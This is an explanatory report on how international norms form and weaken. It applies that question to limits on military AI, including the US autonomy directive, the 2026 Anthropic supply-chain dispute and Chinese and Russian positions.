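# Does a leading state's refusal of limits on military AI lead other states to abandon them?

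## How norms between states form, spread and weaken

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, plan operations and steer drones. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross have proposed limits on such systems. The best known is human control, which requires that people make decisions to use force or be able to stop them. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty on the subject.

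A leading state is one whose military power, technology and alliances make its choices matter to many others, and in most of the cases that scholars have studied it is the United States. When such a state refuses a limit, other governments may decide that a restraint their rivals do not share is too risky, or they may keep the limit and criticise the refuser, as many did over landmines. Military AI is too new to show which response is more likely, so most of the evidence comes from older limits, namely the bans on torture, landmines and cluster munitions, and the disputed rules on drone strikes. The terms used to interpret that evidence come mainly from political scientists who study norms.

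### What counts as a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Most armies wear camouflage, but this is a habit rather than a norm because nobody would condemn an army that did not. Breaking a norm draws disapproval, while keeping one draws praise or, once everyone takes it for granted, no reaction. By this definition, a norm need not be good. Slavery rested on norms too, because slaveholders and many others thought it proper.

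A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary law consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. A state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming is usually exempt, unless the rule is peremptory, meaning that no state may depart from it. Most jurists consider the ban on torture peremptory, as Schmidt and Sikkink note in *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), and several treaties also contain the ban.

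Norms can exist without law. No nuclear-armed state has accepted a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons, but none has used these weapons in war since 1945, which many scholars attribute partly to a taboo. A norm can also put pressure on a state that has rejected the treaty expressing it. In the 1990s, American officials kept explaining why they still needed landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take these explanations as evidence of a norm, because without one the officials would not have needed to explain.

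That example also shows why they distinguish between whether a norm exists and whether states obey it. If "norm" meant only "what states do", nobody could ask whether norms change what states do. But *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) argues that scholars now rarely define the term, which makes it hard to know whether two studies of a weakening norm are about the same sort of thing.

### The life cycle, and running it backwards

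Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the development of a norm. During emergence, committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, then helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which more states adopt it quickly, partly because others have. Governments want to belong and to look legitimate abroad, which helps them at home, and their leaders want others to think well of them. The last stage, which many norms never reach, is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm.

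Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some later adopters faced none. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were early adopters, ten to twenty years ahead of Britain and the United States, so a norm can evidently start without the strongest states.

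Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. Some 60 states backed a landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The figure deserves some caution as a forecast because it comes largely from norms that did spread. Finnemore and Sikkink also offer it as a tentative hypothesis, with no theory yet of why tipping happens when it does.

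Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that it matters which states adopt a norm. A "critical state" is one without which the norm's practical goal suffers. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. South Africa under Nelson Mandela mattered because of its moral standing. Not every critical state has to adopt a norm for it to spread, since the landmine norm cascaded after the United States had refused the treaty. But Finnemore and Sikkink also report the argument that norms spread more easily when states widely seen as successful hold them. If so, a leading state's rejection makes it harder for a norm to spread, even when it does not stop it.

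The 1998 model barely covers decline. *How Norms Die* (2014), an essay on torture and assassination in American policy, observes that scholars had mostly assumed norms would change in a progressive direction. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) adds a fourth stage, regression, in which norms may become obsolete, change, or be replaced by others. In her account, states continue to dispute even internalised norms, and general acceptance of a norm does not guarantee obedience. A reverse cascade would be a rapid form of regression in which states drop a norm partly because others have.

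Scholars disagree about how readily norms die. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, call claims of norm death empirically wrong and theoretically misleading. Panke and Petersohn think norms can die under particular conditions. In their account, a precise norm dies when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and its environment is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable environment survives the challenge. This seems to conflict with the common view, reported by Finnemore and Sikkink, that clear and specific norms are more effective. Both could be true, because precision makes a breach easy to spot but also leaves a powerful objector no room to stay within the rule.

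### Five ways to refuse

"Refusal" covers several different acts, and a leading state can choose among at least five.

1. Never join. The United States has stayed outside the 1997 landmine treaty.
2. Break the rule in secret. From late 2001 the CIA held prisoners in hidden sites abroad and tortured some of them, while officials said in public that the United States did not torture.
3. Break the rule and justify it. A government can admit the conduct and argue that the rule does not apply, or that necessity overrides it.
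4. Withdraw formally. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, in November 2020.
5. Block the rule before it exists. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Geneva treaty forum that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, decides by consensus, so one determined government can stop a text.

Other governments have something different to react to in each case. A state that hides a breach concedes that others would condemn it, while one that defends its breach in public gives others an argument they can reuse. Withdrawal is usually lawful and leaves the remaining members bound, though they may wonder why they should stay. A state's refusal to join may even help a norm's supporters. Petrova argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions gained support partly because great powers opposed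 them. Blocking is the hardest to study, because a rule that was never written has no members to count and no breaches to record.

Real cases mix the categories, and the CIA programme combined public denial with private justification. While it was secret, government lawyers wrote memoranda arguing that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the conflict in Afghanistan, that "torture" meant something much narrower than the law's wording suggested, and that the president could override the prohibition anyway.

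### Disputing how a norm applies, and disputing the norm

Open disagreement about a norm, which researchers call contestation, can weaken or strengthen the norm depending on what the disagreement is about. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things we lost in the fire*, distinguish two kinds. In applicatory contestation, a state accepts the norm but disputes whether it covers a given situation or what it requires there. In validity contestation, a state denies that the norm should govern such situations at all. They claim that only validity contestation tends to weaken a norm. Arguing about application can strengthen it, because the participants have to take the norm as given and work out what it means.

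Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, use AIDS drugs to illustrate the difference between contesting how a norm applies and contesting its validity. Brazil and other states wanted cheap generic versions of patented medicines. Most of the challengers argued that a health emergency called for a wider exemption from the patent rules. Arguing that medicines should never be patented would have contested the rules' validity. The accepted reading of the rules shifted, and states may now produce or import such drugs in more circumstances.

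*International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares four contemporary cases (torture, commercial whaling, the duty to prosecute international crimes, and the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities) with two historical ones, privateering and the slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and stayed robust when the dispute was about how to apply them, provided it did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers moved to attacking a norm's validity when they saw international institutions as procedurally unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead, which gives more reason for concern when the challenger is a leading state.

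Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an attack on a norm's validity can backfire if it provokes enough governments into defending the norm. Scholars also disagree about whether disputes weaken norms. In *Contestation from within*, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) list some who treat any sustained dispute as a sign or cause of erosion, and others who think disputes give norms their legitimacy.

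A government can attack a norm while appearing only to interpret it. Schmidt and Sikkink read the American memoranda this way and call the practice covert validity contestation. They reason that because the torture ban allows no exceptions, arguing for even a narrow one amounts to rejecting the rule. Arguing for an exception to a norm that already allows some would be an ordinary dispute about application, so classifying a government's objection requires knowing exactly what the norm demands.

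### Measuring whether a norm has weakened

Schmidt and Sikkink judge the strength, or robustness, of the torture norm by four measures that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had set out.

| Measure | What it asks | An example from the torture case |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Do states say they accept the norm? | How many states ratify the Convention against Torture, and how many opt out of parts of it |
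| Third-party reactions | Do other states object to violations? | Norway's foreign minister presented the United States with a formal note on its detainees in 2006 |
| Compliance | Do states obey? | A yearly score from 0 to 2 for each country's use of torture, coded from Amnesty International and US State Department reports |
| Implementation | Do states build the norm into their own laws and institutions? | How many states set up national bodies to monitor compliance with the ban |

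Different measures of a norm's strength can give different results. By 2000 more than 120 states had ratified the Convention against Torture, but many of them went on torturing, so the norm looked strong judged by ratifications but not by how states treated prisoners. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement among scholars to the choice of measure. A claim that a norm has "collapsed" or "held" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

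### Why cause is hard to show

When other states abandon a limit soon after a leading state does, they may be imitating it or responding to the same conditions. Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, about a year after the United States, and blamed the American exit. But the two governments had accused each other of violations for years, and worsening relations could account for both departures. Wars and terrorist attacks can also lead many states to change their behavior at once. After September 2001, many governments feared terrorism, and some would have treated prisoners more harshly whatever Washington did.

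Some states were also already inclined to defect. A government that quotes American conduct may be using it as a pretext for something it had long been doing. Prior inclination is hardest to rule out for partner states, those that take part in, supply or host the contested practice, because a leading state may choose partners who have few scruples. Schmidt and Sikkink compared the torture scores of forty states that actively helped the CIA with those of other states. They found no significant difference on average before 2001, though the partners' scores were worse afterwards. This weakens prior inclination as an explanation but does not eliminate it, since two groups with similar records can still differ in what they would do under pressure.

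Abuses are also hard to measure, because publicity about a state's misconduct brings closer monitoring, which can raise its recorded abuses even if nothing has changed. Schmidt and Sikkink think this effect was weak, because a 2007 Council of Europe inquiry exposed European governments, while the rise in scores around that time came almost entirely from states elsewhere. Some indicators allow no before-and-after comparison, because states began setting up the national monitoring bodies only after the American programme had started.

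There are also very few cases. *International Norm Disputes* covers six, which is a lot for this field. The 2025 review groups the explanations for norms gaining or losing strength under five broad headings, from power and coercion to precedent and legalisation. Six cases are too few to test that many explanations against one another, particularly when several apply at once. Theories of how states react to one another, such as threshold and reciprocity models, can help researchers decide what to look for, but they do not add cases.

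### Where limits on military AI stand

Most limits on military AI are recent, and they are either unwritten or set out only in non-binding documents. The general law of war applies to any weapon, but no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, produced texts that states can endorse without legal obligation. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm of human control is still emerging. A leading state's refusal is therefore more likely to prevent a cascade, in which many states adopt the norm in quick succession, than to make states abandon a norm they have already adopted.

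Compliance will also be hard to observe. Outsiders can rarely tell how much attention a human operator gave to a particular strike, and no agreed text specifies how much was necessary. Researchers therefore rely mostly on what governments say and how they react to each other. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the critical states are those that build and field the weapons, including the United States and Russia.

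## What the United States, Russia and China have decided about military AI

The United States was one of the first countries to publish a policy on autonomous weapons, and that policy has never banned them. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the policy, told AI suppliers to accept any lawful military use of their products, and began planning a military command for autonomous warfare. Russia argues that existing law needs no additions. China supports a ban, but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban may not cover any.

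### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on autonomous weapons dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if someone can override it while it runs. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous, even though a person launched it.

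Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase open because the right level varies with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so the standard does not require human control over each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule.

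It does contain demanding rules on testing. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war.

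Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming weapons and other equipment, and non-lethal systems used against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

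The directive is thus a route to approval. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it exists so the department can field autonomous weapons, if it needs them, "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the risks. It is hard to tell how much the process has restrained anyone. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense, and it does not discuss reviews of particular weapons. Just Security knows of no report that American forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the department has never directly denied deploying one.

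### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military (Department of War, 2026). It required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to buy only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth's main reason was speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably a system does what people intend. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive its testing and review rules.

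Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the new clause. The military had been using Claude in its operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on the later appeal ruling. Hegseth met the company's chief executive on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

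The department said it was worried about control over the model. Emil Michael, an under secretary, cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and an episode in which one of the company's executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation abroad. He thought the company might disable its software. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

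Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a designation that rested on a narrow definition of supply-chain risk. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

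On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. The majority held that a company which shapes how its product behaves can be a risk whatever its motives. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

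Both cases concerned who may forbid the military to put AI into fully autonomous weapons, and neither decided whether the military may do so. A supplier that writes such a limit into its contract now risks exclusion, but the department's own limits in Directive 3000.09 stayed in place throughout.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. He also told agencies to make sure no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI. Systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to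 monitor them and take corrective action. The public text does not use the phrase "human judgment", and the memorandum will have a classified annex.

The deadline was 3 September. No rewritten directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. The department may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text.

A rewrite would not necessarily loosen the rules, either. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the memorandum and considers an update sensible because the technology is moving so fast. But he also doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

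Trump immediately rescinded one set of limits, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. The guidance had prohibited uses of AI that included taking people out of decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

Some in Congress want to put limits into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was regulating autonomous weapons without opposing them. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Both were drafts, and Liang considered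 it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass the full Congress.

Meanwhile the department is building forces to use these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and argued that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for nominating its commander. The plan needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025, and the department requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal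 year 2027.

### AI in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and maintains that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. NOTUS cites a report that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Other press reports describe planners choosing targets with Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting software, which ran on Claude. If these reports are right, the Pentagon was relying on Claude in the war while trying to remove it.

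These accounts omit how many targets the software proposed and how long a person spent on each, the details that matter most for human control. American forces also mistakenly hit a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility. NOTUS reports that out-of-date data was the likely cause, but that does not show that AI selected the school.

Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover targeting software of this kind. It applies only to weapons, and it requires no senior review for those that attack only targets an operator has selected. A program could therefore propose a thousand targets in a day, with a person approving each in seconds, and not need senior review. The CSIS analysts want the rewrite to close this gap by treating any software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon in its own right.

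The US armed forces have also revised their general doctrine on targeting. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that relays Western press coverage of an internal document, describes a rule under which humans still initiate action. The document also foresees systems in which AI initiates action under human control, and says that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. Sputnik's account deserves some caution because it relies on press coverage of the document, though it also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs defending the revision as the result of several years' study.

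### The American case

American diplomats have long argued in Geneva that the existing law of war is enough. That law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. On this view, the people who order an attack remain responsible for it, and a ban would outlaw a technology because some users might misuse it. Just Security describes a case that challenges this argument, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, or whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if those attacks were unlawful.

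The United States also claims that autonomy can spare civilians. In 2018 it submitted a paper to the Geneva talks on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons, and NSPM-11 repeats the claim that they are more precise. This is plausible for guidance, since a weapon that recognises its target can miss less often. But better guidance does not correct a wrong entry on a target list, as the strike on the school in Iran shows. AI might catch out-of-date records, or it might cause more of them to be used before anyone checks them. The public evidence from Iran does not show which happened.

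The reason American officials stress most is that rivals will not wait. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The best evidence for this is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that Russia first deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Analysts disagree on how advanced it is, and the CSIS paper contradicts itself, stating in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in a later one that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This is the easiest American reason for other governments to adopt, because each can point to the United States as the rival that will not wait.

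### Russia and China

Russia's legal position is close to the American one. Its delegates in Geneva have argued that humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and does not need modernising. They accept that humans should keep control over weapons, but say each state should decide how to exercise it. They have also argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia has voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons.

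China's position sounds more restrictive. In 2018 its delegation in Geneva backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The paper gives an unacceptable weapon five basic characteristics:

- it is lethal
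- it operates without human intervention or control for the whole of its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expect

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with humanitarian law.

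China's proposed ban seems to cover only weapons that have all five characteristics, in which case it would restrict China very little. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop, and existing law already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. The ban would probably not cover a weapon that complied with Directive 3000.09 either, because the directive requires a way to deactivate it. China accepted a firmer limit on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them.

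### What kind of refusal each decision is

| Decision | Closest kind of refusal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons | Blocking a rule before it exists | There is no treaty to join, break or leave |
| Directive 3000.09 | None | The United States restricts itself, but keeps a route to approval |
| "Any lawful use" and the exclusion of Anthropic | None of the five | The government rejected a supplier's limit, not one between states |
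| Rescinding the 2024 memorandum | Formal withdrawal | It ended a national policy, which bound no other state |
| The rewrite of the directive | Unknown | It would amount to withdrawal if it dropped human judgment or senior review |
| AI-assisted targeting in Iran | No admitted breach | The military maintains that humans decided. If approval was a formality, this would be closer to a hidden breach |
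| Autonomous Warfare Command | None | It adds forces and changes no rule |
| Russia's use of the V2U | Unclear | No treaty forbids it, and the evidence comes largely from Ukraine |
| China's two categories | None openly | China endorses a ban and defines it narrowly |

None of the three governments in the table rejects human control outright. Washington disputes how much judgment is "appropriate" and who may set the limit, Moscow wants each state to choose its own form of control, and Beijing has defined the prohibited weapon so that its own weapons are unlikely to qualify. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, these are mostly disputes about how a norm applies, which they think can leave the norm intact. Schmidt and Sikkink's warning about covert attacks on norms is harder to apply here than it was to torture, because no agreed text defines what human control requires, so nobody can show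 that a government has interpreted that requirement away. Trump's complaint that rivals neglect human oversight resembles the American explanations about landmines in South Korea. It would make little sense unless he expected other governments to think an army ought to have such oversight.

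## Three views of what follows when a leading state refuses a limit

Scholars of earlier norms disagree about how other governments respond when a leading state refuses a limit. On the erosion view, they loosen their own limits. On the resilience view, most of them keep the limit and condemn the refuser. On the rivalry view, governments mainly watch their own adversaries, so a refusal matters most to those that might have to fight the leading state. The predictions below extend this work to military AI.

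### The erosion view: other states follow

In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) asked how the ban on torture could weaken so much in the country that had done most to promote it. He blamed senior members of the Bush administration, who presented torture as a necessary weapon against terrorism. In his account, they broke the rule and also tried to change what Americans thought it required, and many Americans came to see torture as useful and acceptable. He called this weakening "norm regress". He later attributed scholars' neglect of such decline to a "nice norm bias", in an article whose abstract the political scientist Charli Carpenter quotes on the blog Duck of Minerva.

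McKeown was more cautious about the rest of the world, accepting that most people outside the United States still thought the ban right. He warned that the international norm could lose its legitimacy if liberal states tortured again. So the leading state's refusal starts the norm's decline, but the decline continues only if other states with good reputations follow.

Carpenter doubted that he had shown this. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, and she thought other governments' reactions were the better measure. She also asked whether a respected state that breaks a norm might damage its own moral authority as much as the norm. McKeown's argument depends on the damage falling on the norm, while scholars who hold the resilience view expect the state to bear most of it. But Carpenter agreed that claiming a right to do something differs from doing it and denying it. She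 concluded that activists who press a government to state its policy on killing terrorism suspects may succeed only in getting it to claim openly a right it had been exercising quietly.

Christopher Kutz thinks the damage happens earlier, when officials become willing to consider breaking a norm. In *How Norms Die* he argues that American policymakers before September 2001 did not consider torture an option, even though agents sometimes used it in secret. Once officials weigh the benefits of torture, in his view, the norm is gone. American policy on autonomous weapons never had an absolute rule like this, only the flexible standard of "appropriate" human judgment.

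The mechanisms that Finnemore and Sikkink use to explain how norms spread can also explain how one state's refusal spreads. If the support of critical states helps a norm to spread, their refusal may help it to unravel. Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that governments obey norms partly to avoid being labelled rogue states and losing trust and credibility. That label is hard to attach to a government that is only doing what the United States does. They also cite research suggesting that developing countries sometimes acquire advanced weapons for status rather than military need. An army might then buy autonomous weapons because the American army has them, even if no neighbour threatens it.

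Legal precedent gives governments a reason to follow a leading state even if they do not admire it. Verdier and Voeten (2015), in *A Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*, defend their theory from *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law*. They argue that a state may obey a customary rule, even when it would gain from breaking it, because its own breach would set a precedent that weakens a rule it values. In 1903 a Belgian court let a company sue the Netherlands, although the Dutch still held that states were immune from lawsuits in foreign courts. The Dutch could have allowed lawsuits against Belgium in return, but they kept granting every state full immunity for decades. They changed only after most of their export partners had, when their restraint no longer protected the rule.

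Verdier and Voeten add that powerful states that value a rule may tolerate occasional breaches by states that are marginal to the practice. On this theory, a breach by a leading state should do far more damage. *How Does Customary International Law Change?* tests the theory on state immunity, using data on 121 states. Immunity from lawsuits is very different from war, though, and Verdier and Voeten concede that states set aside worries about precedent when their survival is at stake. They also expect customary rules to be less likely to form where threats to survival are common. This is a further reason to think that an American refusal would do more to keep a norm on military AI from forming than to destroy an existing one.

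A refusal can also make it easier for governments to abandon limits they already wanted to drop. Their aims stay the same, but they can repeat the leading state's arguments and point out that critics tolerated the same conduct elsewhere.

If this view is right, Washington's partners and undecided governments would be the first to loosen limits on military AI. They would do so more often after public decisions, such as Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09, than after secret practice, which nobody can cite. They would drop their support for a treaty, soften their national rules on human control, or stop accepting suppliers' restrictions, and they would mention the United States in explaining why. The governments most committed to human control would move last, if at all.

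### How much one state's choice can matter

The Dutch held out until enough other states had changed. Sociologists model such behavior by giving each actor a threshold, the share of others that must act before it does. Suppose ten states keep a limit and the leading state abandons it. The other nine have thresholds of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

If the leading state counts as one state among ten, its refusal makes the share of abandoners 0.1. No other state has a threshold that low, so the other nine keep the limit.

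If the other states give the leading state three times the weight of an ordinary state, the total weight is 12 and the share refusing the limit starts at 3/12, or 0.25. This is enough for the two states with thresholds of 0.2 to abandon the limit, and their departure leads others to do the same.

| Weight of abandoners | Share | States that abandon next (by threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
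| 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 12 of 12 | 1.00 | none left |

The leading state needs a weight of only 2.25 for all ten states to abandon the limit, even though the other nine have the same thresholds as before.

The result depends just as much on the wavering states. If the two states with thresholds of 0.2 had thresholds of 0.3 instead, no other state would follow a leading state with a weight of three. If just one of the two were more committed, with a threshold of 0.9, only five states would abandon the limits, and the other five would keep them.

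The example also shows why a cascade is weak evidence of the leading state's influence. If the leading state again has a weight of one, but one of the two states with a threshold of 0.2 abandons the limit for an unrelated reason, such as a terrorist attack, then two of the ten have left. The other state with a threshold of 0.2 follows, and the rest leave one at a time. An observer would see the same complete collapse, with the leading state out first, and could easily credit that state with more influence than it had.

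The numbers are invented, and real governments can also return to a limit after abandoning it. The example only illustrates the dispute over how much weight other governments give the leading state and how many of them are wavering. Nobody has measured either for military AI.

### The resilience view: norms hold without the leader

Scholars who hold the resilience view think a norm can survive a breach, much as a law against theft stays in force when somebody steals. For them, what matters is how other states respond. If other governments condemn the breach, they restate the rule, and the state that broke it suffers for it.

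Percy and Sandholtz re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring states to declare war. They conclude that none of them died. In their view, norms may become obsolete, other norms may replace them, or states may modify them, but they disappear only when the activity they regulate disappears. Percy and Sandholtz argue that scholars wrongly declare norms dead because they study each one in isolation, although a larger body of rules helps support it, and because they treat compliance as the main sign of a norm's strength, although norms have recovered from long periods of widespread violation.

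Human control over weapons is also part of the law of war, and the United States, Russia and China all accept that this law applies to autonomous weapons. A resilience theorist could therefore expect human control to return through that existing law even if a treaty fails, because someone will have to explain who was responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

But Percy and Sandholtz's argument is hard to test, because they count a modified norm as a surviving one. Suppose armies came to interpret human control as one officer approving a thousand targets a day. The norm would count as surviving, though it would no longer limit much. Percy and Sandholtz make a good case against declaring norms dead too readily, but it does not settle whether a surviving norm still restrains anyone.

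Law and institutions also help norms survive. Panke and Petersohn, who are more willing than Percy and Sandholtz to say that norms die, find that challengers often negotiate when a norm is part of an international regime or organisation. A negotiated change usually keeps part of the rule.

Stigma is another reason why limits may outlast a powerful state's refusal. Finnemore and Sikkink summarise the work of Richard Price, who denied that states banned chemical weapons because these were uniquely terrible. He thought other weapons were just as bad, and partly credited the ban to the association with poison, which was already forbidden. He also showed how campaigners used graphic pictures of injuries to build support for a ban on landmines. Once people regard a weapon as shameful, a government damages its reputation by using it, even if it never signed a ban. The United States signed the 1925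 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons but did not ratify it until 1975, yet the Americans, British and Germans did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. Adam Bower has made a related argument about treaties that the great powers did not join, including the landmine ban.

*From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) uses the case of torture to show that international institutions can turn a breach into a clearer rule. In Lesch's account, a court, commission or expert committee has to establish what happened and decide that the rule forbids it, and its reasoning then shapes later law. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had broken the torture prohibition, and the definition they developed went into the 1984 Convention against Torture. Their decisions also left it unclear how severe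 ill-treatment had to be to count as torture, so Lesch does not claim that every finding makes a rule stronger.

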